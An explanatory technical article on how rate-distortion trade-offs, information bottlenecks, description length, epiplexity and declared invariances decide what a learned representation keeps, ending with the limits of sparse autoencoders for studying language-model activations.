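In an autoencoder, the metric is less visible because the decoder supplies it. Alemi and colleagues trained 12 architectures on black-and-white MNIST digits, combining two encoders, two decoders and three forms of m(t). They made 209 runs with λ between 0.1 and 10. The table covers one architecture, with a simple encoder, a powerful autoregressive decoder and a flexible m(t).

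| λ | Rate, nats | Distortion, nats | Sum, nats | What the reconstructions preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Nothing about the input (an 8 came back as a 3) |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | The digit and the width of its strokes |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128.4 | The digit and its style |
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 160.8 | Nearly every pixel |

Alemi and colleagues call the model at λ = 1.0 a semantic encoder and regard it as close to what unsupervised learning should achieve. For example, it reconstructed a 2 as a similar 2 with a loop at the bottom that the original lacked. They assigned such names by looking at the reconstructions and did not measure how much information T held about the digit.

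The first two rows have almost the same sum, although one representation is empty and the other identifies the digit. The lowest sum in any run was 80.2 nats, which is also an upper limit on the entropy of the images. Both models therefore lie within half a nat of the straight line on which all encoders have equal sums at λ = 1. The pattern recurred on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, where 14 models came within a nat of the best sum at rates from 0.007 to 10.9 nats.

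The training schedule probably helped determine where on the line the model stopped. For the runs in the table, Alemi and colleagues started with a low weight on the rate and raised it gradually, so the network had already learned to use T by the time the weight reached its final value. Semantic encoders were rare at λ = 1, where the paper reports one among the 12 architectures in one place and none in another.

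These images also contain a known amount of noise. Their makers turned each grey pixel black or white at random, with a probability that depended on its brightness, and Alemi and colleagues estimated the entropy of these random choices at about 22 nats per image. A representation that recorded only the grey image could not bring the distortion below 22 nats. At λ = 0.15 the distortion is 8.1, so T must hold at least roughly 14 nats about the random choices, and at λ = 0.1 at least 17. Lowering λ therefore made the network record noise along with the style of the digit. Nothing in the objective marks 22 nats as the place to stop, and that figure is known only because the noise was added artificially and could be measured.

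The last row also shows how loose the bound on the rate can be. A perfect copy of an image needs at most 80.2 nats, but the network's rate was 156 nats and it still lost some detail. At least 76 nats of that rate come from the mismatch between m(t) and the true distribution of T.

### Recovering a hidden variable

Alemi and colleagues also built a small example in which they knew the right answer. A hidden variable takes one of two values, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Each value produces readings from its own Gaussian. The readings are sorted into 30 bins, and the model receives only the bin. The hidden variable has an entropy of 0.61 nats, and the bin carries 0.5 nats of information about it.

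Ordinary training at λ = 1 reproduced the distribution of the readings almost perfectly, but the rate was only 0.0002 nats, so T carried almost no information about them. Alemi and colleagues then trained the same model to minimise D + |0.5 − R|, which holds the rate near 0.5 nats. This model also matched the distribution, and its representation split into two groups that corresponded closely to the hidden variable. Dozens of random starts gave essentially the same results.

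That success is surprising because, with unrestricted models, an encoder that noisily records whether the bin's number is odd or even could have the same rate as one that records the hidden variable, and the two would then tie. If they had really tied, different random starts should have led to different encoders.

The paper's main text describes the models as very flexible and nonparametric, but the encoder in its appendix has only 60 parameters, whereas a free table of probabilities would need 870. Each value of T has its own w and b, and its score is a function of (wx − b)², where x is apparently the bin's position. (The printed formula seems to have a misplaced minus sign.) Along the row of bins, the scores of any two values of T can therefore change order at most twice, so no such encoder can separate odd bins from even ones. The formula treats neighbouring bins as similar, but the mutual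 information does not depend on which bins are neighbours.

This can't be the whole explanation, because some smooth encoders should tie as well. A sharp cut that splits off the lowest 20 percent of readings also has a rate of about 0.5 nats. A restricted decoder could rule it out. In the appendix, the decoder has the same form as the encoder, which would produce a single hump for each value of T, and only the two original Gaussians would then fit the data well. But such a decoder could not have matched the two-humped data with an empty T, as the model from ordinary training did. The actual decoder was probably more flexible than the formula, and it is unclear from the appendix what picked out the hidden variable.

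Alemi and colleagues write that the target rate was the only information about the true process they gave the model. If the appendix is even roughly right, the model also had the order of the bins and a family of smooth curves suited to Gaussian data.

### Labels that survive compression

The autoencoder never sees MNIST's labels, so one can check afterwards whether a compressed representation kept the label information. Fertig, Arbabi and Alemi (2018) did this for the same set of architectures in *β-VAEs can retain label information even at high compression*. They compare keeping label information to drawing the red balls from a bag of 100 that contains three. Someone who draws 70 balls will often get all three, but someone who gets all three in a draw of ten can probably tell the colours apart.

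After training each β-VAE, Fertig and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the digit from T, and used its log loss to estimate how much information T had kept about the digit. They compared the results with several baselines. One was a hypothetical method that discards information at random from a perfect compression of about 80 nats. At a rate of 20 nats, it would keep a quarter of the information about the digit, or 0.58 of 2.3 nats. Another was PCA with 30 components and added Gaussian noise, which tests how much of the information about the digit comes from the directions of largest variance.

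Many β-VAEs did much better than both. Those with pixelwise decoders generally kept most of the label information at about 17 nats or more, and one with an autoregressive decoder did so at about 8. Near 20 nats, the best representations came within 0.05 nats of the label information that a fully trained classifier could extract from the original images. The preference for labels was therefore real, and stronger than squared error with linear components could explain.

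Fertig and colleagues attribute it to the pixelwise decoder, which counts a fact once for every pixel it affects, as in the example of the switch shown on two pixels. The digit's identity affects much of the image, so an encoder that can keep only a little information benefits from recording it. Chen and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, a pixel independent of all the others, which a pixelwise decoder can model without T, but they add that such independence is rare in real images.

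On Omniglot the preference largely disappeared. When the label was the character's alphabet, most models did no better than discarding information at random, though a few with rates near 10 nats did somewhat better. The preference was stronger when the label was the character's identity, but still much weaker than on MNIST. Fertig and colleagues suggest trying more powerful models. Another possibility is that the alphabet, though natural for a linguist to keep, is a poor match for the structure the decoder captures, since two characters from one alphabet may share few pixels.

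### The same rate with a different reconstruction target

Comparing whole architectures changes many things at once. Seybold, Fertig and colleagues (2019) ran a more controlled comparison in *Dueling Decoders*. They kept the same encoder and autoregressive decoder but added a second decoder during training, which had to reconstruct some aspect of the image from the same T. They removed this second decoder before testing, so it could affect the result only through what the encoder and main decoder had learned.

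The table shows results for MNIST digits converted to black and white with a fixed brightness threshold. For each target, Seybold and colleagues report the model with the most accurate label predictions among those with rates below 10 nats. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier that sees the target itself.

| What the second decoder reconstructs | Rate, nats | Digit identified from T | Digit identified from the target |
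|---|---|---|---|
| No second decoder | 8.0 | 58% | – |
| Every pixel separately | 9.8 | 94% | 99% |
| Changes between neighbouring pixels | 9.4 | 91% | 99% |
| Brightness counts for each row and column | 9.0 | 82% | 90% |
| Brightness counts for the whole image | 8.1 | 50% | 32% |

The rates differ by less than 2 nats, while accuracy ranges from 50 to 94 percent. The differences in rate can hardly account for this. The model with no second decoder and the one that counts brightness over the whole image both have rates close to 8 nats, but they are far less accurate than another model in the same study, which reached 92 percent at 8.1 nats. The reconstruction target, which is part of the error measure, largely determined whether T contained the digit.

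The last column suggests choosing a target by checking how well a classifier can predict the labels from it, as Seybold and colleagues recommend. This check requires labels, so the choice of target reintroduces the relevance variable. They also observe that images and text need different targets. An earlier text model used a second decoder to reconstruct which words occur, without their order. The equivalent target for images, the brightness count, was the least useful in these experiments.

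Penalizing departures from a target rate had recovered the hidden variable in the toy model, but it worked less well on digits. When Seybold and colleagues tried it there, a classifier could identify only 53 percent of the digits from the representation at 10 nats. With the same architecture, gradually raising the weight on the rate during training gave 92 percent at 9.2 nats. So how a model is trained can matter as much as an explicit change to the objective.

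The best decoder also depended on the data. On three versions of MNIST, an autoregressive decoder by itself gave much less label information than a pixelwise one, with accuracies of 42 to 58 percent against 79 to 82 percent. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the autoregressive decoder did better, with 78 percent against 71 percent.

*Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) had already proposed a second decoder, a pixelwise one, because such a decoder can represent dependencies between pixels only through T. Once T contains that information, ignoring it gives the autoregressive decoder no advantage. Seybold and colleagues point out that this earlier work did not measure how much information T held about labels.

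They also tested whether a model needs the second decoder to keep using T. When they switched it off partway through training, the models kept using T and settled at different rates and distortions, but the sum of rate and distortion was nearly the same. This is roughly what we would expect if many encoders tie at λ = 1. It is harder to reconcile with the argument of Chen and colleagues that an autoregressive model should usually end with an empty T even after perfect training. The two are compatible if the advantage of an empty T is small, because training lasted only 20,000 steps and Chen and colleagues say their argument applies only when the optimisation works well.

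### Encoders that discard nothing

All these models lose some of the input. An encoder that loses nothing gives a cleaner test of mutual information as an objective, because the mutual information between its input and output is the same whatever its weights. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) describes experiments with encoders of this kind, called invertible networks. If mutual information determined how useful a representation is, training such a network could not make its representation more or less useful.

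In the first experiment, the researchers trained invertible encoders to maximise two common estimates of mutual information. A linear classifier did better on the learned representations than on the raw pixels. The true mutual information was at its maximum throughout, so the improvement must have come from the estimators favouring some encoders over others. In the second experiment, they trained an encoder to make a linear classifier perform as badly as possible. The classifier did worse on its representations than on raw pixels, although the mutual information was again maximal.

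An invertible encoder also keeps all the information the input contains about the label. The good and bad encoders therefore differed only in how they arranged that information, which matters to a linear classifier. With a more powerful classifier, the two might be nearly equivalent.

A similar tie affects disentanglement, the attempt to make each coordinate of T represent one factor, such as the slant or thickness of a digit. Seybold and colleagues mention two earlier groups who raised λ for this purpose. Suppose m(t) is a standard Gaussian, which rotation leaves unchanged. Rotating T and letting the decoder undo the rotation then changes neither the rate nor the distortion, so an encoder with slant on one axis and thickness on the other scores the same as one that mixes them on both. Requiring the encoder to add independent noise to each coordinate, as the simple encoder of Alemi and colleagues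 does, can break the tie and favor particular axes, because a rotated encoder generally no longer meets that requirement.

*Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization* (2018) reports that maximising the information between T and the whole input is often not enough to produce a useful representation. The method it proposes, Deep InfoMax, can instead maximise the average information between T and local regions of the image. Like a pixelwise decoder, this average counts a fact once for every region it appears in, so it favours what the regions have in common. A user who knows whether they want the representation for classification or reconstruction can make it more suitable for that purpose by changing the balance between local and whole-image information. They must also choose the size of the regions, which affects which details count as shared.

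## Criteria that use neither labels nor a freely chosen error measure

The distribution of a single reading could not distinguish the switch from the coin, so a method that reliably keeps the switch must use something else. This is usually a set of labels or an error measure, but researchers have also proposed using a known noise level, the length of the shortest description, a second part of the data, or a list of changes that should make no difference. These alternatives seem to depend less on the user's taste, but each still has to be supplied.

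### Compressing to a known noise level

Suppose that a clean signal S reaches the encoder only as a noisy input X, and that someone knows p(x|s), the probability of each input given each clean signal. One can then let t stand for a possible clean signal and define the distortion as the surprise of x if t were the true one:

d(x,t) = −log p(x|S = t).

The target average distortion is H(X|S), the uncertainty that the noise creates. *The Performance of Compression-Based Denoisers* (Song, Özgür and Weissman, 2025) shows that compressing X to this distortion removes noise even when no measure of the difference between T and S has been specified.

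The idea goes back to Natarajan's Occam filters (1995), which compress a signal until the error is as large as the noise. *Statistical Physics and Information Theory Perspectives on Linear Inverse Problems* (2017) describes Donoho's Kolmogorov sampler (2002), which looks for a signal with a short description that fits the noisy data to within the noise level. Weissman and Ordentlich (2005) used the negative log probability of the noise as the distortion measure for additive noise. Song and colleagues extend the method to other kinds of noise, such as the loss of symbols in transmission.

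The proof relies on the decoder gap from the β-VAE calculation, which here is the average divergence of the true p(x|t) from the noise distribution around t. Because the gap is never negative, the rate at an average distortion of H(X|S) is at least H(X) − H(X|S), which equals I(X;S). An encoder reaches this minimum only if the inputs behind each t scatter around it exactly as the noise would scatter them. If different distributions of clean signals always produce different distributions of inputs, T must then be related to X in the same way as S is. In other words, the encoder picks at random among the clean signals that could have produced x, with the correct probabilities. (For long sequences, the theorem describes what codes approach as the length grows.)

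This amounts to log loss with a decoder restricted to the noise distribution, much like the Gaussian decoder of a β-VAE, but the noise model also determines how far to compress. Gaussian noise of variance n gives squared error with the water level at n. In the switch and coin example, if the noise model says that each reading contains the correct switch state plus a fresh coin flip, the distortion is 1 bit when t matches the switch and infinite otherwise. H(X|S) is 1 bit, and the best encoder records the switch. If someone instead supplied a noise model in which the coin is the signal and the switch is noise, the best encoder would record the coin.

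Song and colleagues prove that picking at random gives exactly twice the mean squared error of the best possible denoiser, which outputs the average of the plausible clean signals. For independent fair bits that the noise flips 10 percent of the time, the compressed version is wrong 18 percent of the time, so it is worse than the noisy input. The method needs regularities in the source, such as neighbouring pixels that tend to agree. Its output does have the same statistics as clean signals, whereas an average of plausible signals often looks too smooth.

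Song and colleagues tested the principle on photographs of faces by adding Gaussian noise and compressing the results with JPEG and with a neural codec trained on squared error. For one photograph, they varied the neural codec's error and averaged over 200 samples of noise. The output came closest to the clean photograph when the codec's error matched the noise level. They caution that this is not a strict validation, because photographs violate the theorem's assumptions. *DeCompress* (2025) also describes the success of such methods on images as limited, despite their solid theory.

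According to *Rate-Distortion via Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2008), a lossy coder that works well for every source, followed by simple post-processing, gives an optimal denoiser even when the distribution of clean signals is unknown. But the coder still needs the distortion measure and the distortion level, and both come from the noise model.

### Splitting a description into a model and a remainder

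Description length offers a way to look for structure without knowing the noise. The Kolmogorov complexity C(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Changing the programming language changes C(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. One can also describe x in two parts, by first specifying a set A that contains it and then saying which member it is. This takes about

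C(A) + log₂|A| bits,

where |A| is the number of members. The set serves as a model of x, and the choice of member is the random remainder.

Consider a string of 500 zeros followed by the results of 500 fair coin tosses. The table gives approximate lengths for four sets.

| Set that contains the string | Bits for the set | Bits for the member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 1,000 bits | Few | 1,000 | 1,000 |
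| Those that begin with 500 zeros | Few | 500 | 500 |
| Those that also match the first 250 tosses | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| The string alone | 500 | 0 | 500 |

The last three sets tie for the lowest total, because each toss recorded in the model saves one bit in the remainder. The same tie occurs under log loss, but here there is a reason to stop at the second set. It is the simplest of the three, so one can count the run of zeros as structure and the tosses as noise. Kolmogorov's structure function gives the log-size of the smallest set available for each number of bits used to describe the set. In the example, it drops almost at once from 1,000 to 500 and then falls by one for each additional bit.

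Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, extend this to lossy compression of a single string. The rate at distortion δ is the complexity of the simplest string y within distance δ of x, so it requires no source distribution. Single strings can behave quite differently from Shannon's averages. For some strings, raising the permitted share of wrong bits from 1/6 to 1/3 barely lowers the rate, but raising it further lowers the rate steeply. Shannon's rate-distortion curve can't have this shape because it is convex.

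Vereshchagin and Vitányi's main result for denoising is a proof that, among the permitted sets of a given size that contain x, the simplest is also nearly the best fit for x. A set fits x badly if x has some simple property that most members of the set lack. For example, the set of all strings is a bad fit for a string of zeros. Suppose that noise flips up to a fraction δ of the bits in a clean string. With high probability, the simplest string within distance δ of the noisy string then differs from it by a pattern that looks random, as one would expect if the denoising had succeeded.

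Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so in practice it has to be approximated with a real compressor. In *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, de Rooij and Vitányi used standard compression techniques and report good denoising, although the search was slow. One experiment, which Vereshchagin and Vitányi also describe, used a black-and-white picture of a cross with added noise. Reproducing the noisy picture exactly took about 3,100 bits. At about 250 bits, the best description differed from the clean cross in only three pixels, and bits beyond that began to record noise. The distortion curve of the noisy picture levelled off sharply at the same rate, so one could have found the right rate without seeing the clean cross or knowing how much noise there was.

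This success depends on permitting only balls, sets of all pictures that differ from a central picture in at most some number of pixels. Describing a ball means naming its centre, so the model had to contain a particular cross. If all sets are permitted, the simplest adequate model can be much vaguer. Suppose the switch changes at rare, random moments in a long recording of the switch and the coin. The set of all recordings with that number of changes reaches the lowest total, to within a small term, and its description contains neither the coin flips nor the moments when the switch changed. A set that fixes the history of the switch reaches the same total, and so does one that fixes the coin flips. A criterion based on description length therefore puts the rule that the switch changes rarely in the model, but leaves the switch's particular history in the random remainder.

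### Limiting the observer's computing time

Allowing unlimited computing time also makes some complicated things look too simple. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that expands a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient test can distinguish from true coin flips. The shortest description of the sequence is just the program and the seed, but someone who knows the program and not the seed cannot efficiently predict the sequence.

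Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, therefore limit the time that a model may take. Consider programs P that assign probabilities to data and can also generate samples, all within a fixed time. Choose the one that minimises

|P| + average of −log₂ P(X),

where |P| is the program's length in bits and X is usually an entire dataset. They call |P| for the best program the epiplexity of the data, meaning the structure that an observer with this budget can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable.

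For observers limited to polynomial time, the output of a pseudorandom generator provably has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. If the seed has k bits and the output has n, the Shannon entropy is k, while the time-bounded entropy is close to n. Unlike mutual information, epiplexity can therefore change under encryption. After a collection of photographs is encrypted with a randomly drawn key, an observer with limited time can learn almost nothing from it.

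Finzi and colleagues trained language models on elementary cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell repeatedly updates based on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Given a random starting row, the models had to predict the row of 64 cells that results after 48 updates. Rule 15 produces simple patterns, and the training loss quickly settled at a low value. Under rule 30, the models made no progress, so nearly everything counted as unpredictable. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, which indicates high epiplexity along with some unpredictable content. All three rules are deterministic and about equally short, so program length without a time limit would hardly distinguish them.

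The numbers are estimates from neural networks, since nobody can search all programs. The faster method adds up how far the loss during training exceeds its final value, which Finzi and colleagues acknowledge is a heuristic. It usually gives values several times larger than a more rigorous method that takes 2 to 10 times as long, but the two mostly rank datasets similarly. The proven lower bound on structure is modest. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, there are data whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, but the proof does not construct an example.

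The line between structure and noise depends on the order of the data and on what the observer already knows, as well as on the computing budget. When Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games, placing the final board before the moves gave higher epiplexity than placing it after them, although both versions contain the same information. The difference disappeared at small computing budgets. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the epiplexity of simulated market data can collapse once the observer has the simulator's code.

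Epiplexity does not determine which facts to keep about one photograph. A model of many photographs may capture what faces generally look like, but the identity of the person in a given picture is part of the particular outcome, so it counts towards the time-bounded entropy. Finzi and colleagues propose the measure for choosing training data, where the aim is general knowledge. They stress that it does not measure whether the structure is relevant to a specific task.

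### Judging one part of the data by another

The table shows the bottleneck objective at β = 2 when the relevance variable Y is again a second reading, with the same switch and a new coin flip.

| What T records of the first reading | Rate, bits | Information about the second reading, bits | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The signal bit | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| The coin bit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
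| Whether the two bits agree | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both bits half the time, otherwise nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both bits | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Recording the signal is now best under an objective that uses neither a label nor a measure of how close two readings are. Encrypting each reading separately would not change the table. But if the second reading repeated the coin and showed a different switch, recording the coin would be best under the same objective.

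When the parts are the past and future of one system, the information they share is called predictive information, and someone must choose how far ahead to predict. Suppose a slow switch changes with probability 1 percent at each step and a fast one with probability 30 percent. If Y is the state one step ahead, the bottleneck starts to keep the slow switch when β exceeds 1.04 and the fast one when β exceeds 6.25. Ten steps ahead, the thresholds are about 1.5 and 90 million. At β = 10, the bottleneck therefore keeps the fast switch as structure for one-step prediction but discards it as noise for ten-step prediction.

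Schmitt and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for systems whose future depends only on their present state. If slow and fast variables are clearly separated, the most compressed useful description keeps the slowest variable. Physicists traditionally look for slow variables for other reasons, so this agreement supports the criterion. Using mutual information instead of a distance between predicted and actual states also makes the problem simpler, because one can find the encoder first and then work out how the compressed description evolves. With a distance, both generally have to be found together.

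Letting β grow without limit removes both the trade-off and the choice of lead time. In *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000) group two histories together if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. These groups, called causal states, are the simplest description that loses no predictive information, and the bottleneck should arrive at them as β goes to infinity. The recording of a switch and a coin has two causal states, one for each position of the switch. Shalizi and Crutchfield call the linear trade-off and the value of β ad hoc, and prefer causal states for representing the intrinsic structure of a process. They recommend the bottleneck for practical lossy compression, where predicting slightly less well may save many bits. Causal states also have to keep the fast switch, however little it affects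 the future.

A related condition defines a natural latent. A variable is a natural latent of two readings if the readings are independent given the variable and each reading alone determines it. The switch meets both conditions. Suppose another variable W does too. Each reading determines W, and the readings are independent given the switch, so W is independent of itself given the switch. This is possible only if the switch determines W. By the same argument, W determines the switch, so the two carry the same information. This uniqueness is attractive, but noise in the readings can break the exact conditions. If each reading shows the switch wrongly one time in ten, neither reading determines it, and no variable meets both conditions. A bottleneck tolerates this noise, because the two readings still share 0.32 bits and recording the coin still adds no relevant information.

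With many parts, one can use total correlation, which is the sum of the entropies of the parts minus the entropy of the whole. It is zero when the parts are independent. For n readings of a fixed switch, each with its own coin flip, the readings' entropies sum to 2n bits and the whole has n + 1 bits, so the total correlation is n − 1 bits. Knowing the switch reduces it to zero, and knowing one of the coin flips leaves it unchanged.

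Total correlation also explains the behaviour of pixelwise decoders. The best such decoder has a log loss equal to H(X|T) plus whatever total correlation among the pixels remains once T is known. If m(t) is exact, the β-VAE's objective is therefore

D + λR = constant + (λ − 1) I(X;T) − (total correlation that T explains).

The middle term is the empty objective from the case Y = X. The last term makes the encoder keep what pixels have in common, such as the repeated bit in the three-pixel example. A β-VAE with this kind of decoder already uses parts of the input to evaluate other parts, where each part is a single pixel.

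The parts may share more than one kind of structure. Chechik and Tishby, in *Extracting relevant structures with side information*, give the example of documents that one can group by subject or by writing style. They add a second variable Y⁻ that contains only the unwanted structure, and minimise

I(X;T) − β[I(T;Y⁺) − γ I(T;Y⁻)],

where Y⁺ is the ordinary relevance variable and γ sets how strongly to avoid the unwanted information. They tested this on messages from two newsgroups, one about IBM-compatible hardware and one about Mac hardware, using messages from science newsgroups as Y⁻. The average accuracy of the grouping rose from about 55 to about 63 percent, where random grouping would give about 50. The improvement is modest, and the user now has to supply two variables. Still, Chechik and Tishby argue that people often find it easier to say what is irrelevant than what is relevant.

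### Declaring which changes and tasks matter

One can also specify which changes to the input should make no difference. Furutanpey and Bunte (2026), in *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding*, credit a version of this idea to Dubois, Bloem-Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *Lossy compression for lossless prediction*. Dubois et al. measure how much worse predictions become across a whole family of tasks whose answers don't change under the same transformations.

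If no task of interest depends on the sign, the inputs from the source that emits −2, −1, 1 or 2 fall into two groups, {−1, 1} and {−2, 2}. A representation that records only the group, which is the magnitude, supports every such task without loss. Identifying the group is itself one of the tasks, so the lowest rate is the entropy of the group, here 1 bit. If the tasks are instead unaffected by exchanging 1 with 2 and −1 with −2, the groups are the positive and the negative numbers, and the representation records the sign.

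Declared changes can also produce a second view. If we give each number a random sign and use the result as Y, the two versions share only the magnitude. Cropping or recolouring a photograph at random also produces a second view, so a two-view method can use declared changes instead of a second camera.

Furutanpey and Bunte work with explicit lists of tasks. Their "task scope" includes the predictions to support, the errors each one may make, what the encoder can observe and which decoders are available. They show that a small addition to the list can make earlier savings impossible. In one of their examples, a source takes the values 0 to 5 with equal probability, and an encoder sees only which of the pairs {0, 1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5} the value belongs to. Leaving aside the label noise in the full example, this is enough to decide whether the value is at least 2, but not whether it is at least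 3, for which the best possible guess is wrong one time in six.

Information can matter even if it never changes the best answer. Another of their examples has three classes and an independent plus or minus sign. The original task is to report the class, with errors allowed 35 percent of the time. An added task is to predict a noisy target, for which the best prediction is again the class, with errors allowed 49.9 percent of the time. The sign affects how much a mistake about the class increases the error on the added task. For an input from either of the first two classes, wrongly naming the third raises the error probability by about 0.05 under one sign and 0.60 under the other. An encoder with access to the sign can make its mistakes where they add little error, and meets both requirements with 0.635 bits. An encoder with access only to the class needs 0.819 bits. If no errors are allowed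 on the original task, both encoders need the same number of bits. Whether the sign counts as noise therefore depends on the permitted error as well as on the tasks.

The same problem appeared with real images. Furutanpey and Bunte compressed the internal features of an image classifier and allowed accuracy to drop by up to three percentage points on 30 broad categories and five points on 240 narrow ones. The code they trained only on broad categories lost more accuracy than allowed on both sets of categories in test images. The code trained on both sets stayed within the limits, but used 0.267 bits per pixel instead of 0.198. In a different experiment on small images, codes trained to preserve only the outputs for 20 broad categories still contained much of the information needed for 100 narrow ones, which the researchers recovered by fitting a new decoder. Declaring a task guarantees at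 most that the information needed for it survives, and a trained encoder may also keep details it was allowed to discard.

### How arbitrary the added ingredients are

Measurement can correct a wrong noise model, as with the camera and the grey card, but the inputs alone are often not enough. Independent Gaussian readings with a variance of 10 could combine signal variance of 9 with noise variance of 1, or the reverse, and both accounts fit any amount of data equally well. Measuring the noise requires repeated readings of something unchanged, so a known noise level often depends on having had a second view at some point. Even then, a speck of dust on the sensor would appear in every reading and pass for signal. One can reply that a different sensor would expose the dust, and that a distortion measure offers no comparable test.

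Two-view methods face a more basic difficulty, since the overlap between parts depends on how the data are stored. If two readings of one switch each record its state and a separate coin flip, together they contain three independent bits. A lossless compressor could store each bit once, and then no division of the stored bits would leave any overlap to find. Dividing the original data by time or instrument is better justified than dividing the compressed bits, because it reflects how the data arose. Someone still has to judge whether the instruments share only what matters. For example, two cameras in one room share the lighting as well as the objects, so a researcher who cares only about the objects would have to change the lighting between pictures.

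Description length requires the fewest choices from the user. If all sets are permitted, the user chooses only a programming language, and the effect of that choice is bounded by a constant. However, a random but important fact, such as when the switch changed, then ends up in the remainder. Restricting the sets to balls around particular pictures solves this problem for the noisy cross but reintroduces a distance measure. A limit on computation seems less arbitrary than a distance because it can describe the resources of an actual observer. Two observers with different limits may then disagree about what counts as structure, and Finzi and colleagues treat that dependence on the observer as an essential property of information rather than a defect.

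Declaring invariances comes closest to choosing Y by hand, because the user supplies the rule that assigns each input to a group, and that group is a relevance variable. A declaration can also discard important information without the user noticing. For example, ignoring rotation in handwritten digits makes a 6 indistinguishable from a 9, since half a turn changes one into the other. However, a single declaration covers every task unaffected by the ignored differences and requires no labelled examples. People can often say that small shifts of a photograph don't matter even when they can't list the questions they will later ask about it.

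For data from a physical process, noise models and divisions into views seem the least arbitrary of these ingredients, because further measurements can correct them. Neither can be checked for a collection of unrelated photographs from unknown cameras.

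## What studies of language-model activations show about reconstruction error

A language model represents each token of a text (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer before predicting the next token. Researchers study these lists, called activations, to find out what information the model has extracted from the text. They have no labels for what an activation contains and no reference signal with known content for measuring its noise. They usually train a sparse autoencoder to reproduce the activations themselves, typically by minimizing squared error.

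### The loss of a sparse autoencoder

The motivation is the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and using only a few features at a time. A sparse autoencoder therefore approximates an activation x by a sum of a few directions dⱼ from a large dictionary:

x̂ = b + Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ.

An encoder computes the coefficients zⱼ from x and sets most of them to zero. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and the list z is the representation T. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss, written here with φ for the weight on sparsity:

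average of ‖x − x̂‖² + φ Σⱼ |zⱼ|.

Some versions drop the penalty and instead keep only the k largest coefficients. They are known as TopK autoencoders.

The activation is both the input and the thing to reconstruct, so this is the case Y = X with a fixed-variance Gaussian decoder. The sparsity penalty takes the place of the rate in a β-VAE, but it doesn't measure how much information the choice of active latent carries. If one latent is active, the penalty depends only on the size of its coefficient, while the latent's identity can carry up to 6.6 bits in a dictionary of 100 and 16.2 bits in a dictionary of 73,728. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that a large enough dictionary could give every data point its own entry. A single active latent would then reproduce each activation exactly,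 so the code would be extremely sparse even though the dictionary held a complete copy of the data.

The squared error also depends on the scale of each activation coordinate, which can be arbitrary. In a network without normalisation layers, multiplying a coordinate by 10 and dividing the weights that read it by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But the same proportional error in that coordinate then adds 100 times as much to the autoencoder's loss.

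A toy model in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and reconstructs them under squared error, with each feature's error weighted at 0.9 times that of the one before. The trained model represented 22 features well and dropped the 10 with the lowest weights, all of which were below a tenth of the largest weight. The paper notes that nobody coded which features to drop. But the features all have the same distribution and differ only in their weights, so reversing the order of the weights should make the model drop the features at the other end of the list.

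### Good reconstructions with the wrong features

Even with the metric and the sparsity fixed, very different descriptions can have the same reconstruction error. For example, one autoencoder might reproduce the activation (1, 0) exactly but return (0, ½) for (0, 1), while another returns (½, 0) for (1, 0) and reproduces (0, 1) exactly. Both use one latent per activation and have the same squared error, but each preserves a different coordinate exactly, so which one someone needs depends on the coordinate they want to read off. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves a general version of this result, in which the two reconstructions also perform equally well on average over all linear readouts.

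Perfect reconstruction doesn't settle the matter either. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers activations that all lie along one direction v, and proves that infinitely many TopK autoencoders reproduce them without error. The construction takes a direction u perpendicular to v and uses the pair

d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u and d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u.

Adding the two latents cancels u and leaves a multiple of v. At θ = 80°, each latent is nearly perpendicular to v, with a cosine of 0.17. A second autoencoder could replace u with a direction perpendicular to both u and v, and its latents would have a cosine of only 0.03 with those of the first. Removing one latent of a pair would leave a squared error about eight times the squared length of the original activation, so an experimenter who deleted latents one at a time would badly misjudge what each one represents.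 A penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients would discourage this solution, because the coefficients have to grow as the latents turn away from v, but a limit on the number of active latents would not.

Korznikov and colleagues tested how often trained autoencoders find the right features when those features are known. They built 100-dimensional artificial activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three architectures explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of these three found 3 of the 3,200 directions, counting a cosine above 0.8 as a match.

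The experiment shows that a respectable reconstruction score is weak evidence of having found the features. It doesn't show that the best solution under squared error is wrong, because the three failing architectures' reconstructions were much worse than the best possible one. The true directions with their true coefficients would reproduce every activation exactly at the same average sparsity.

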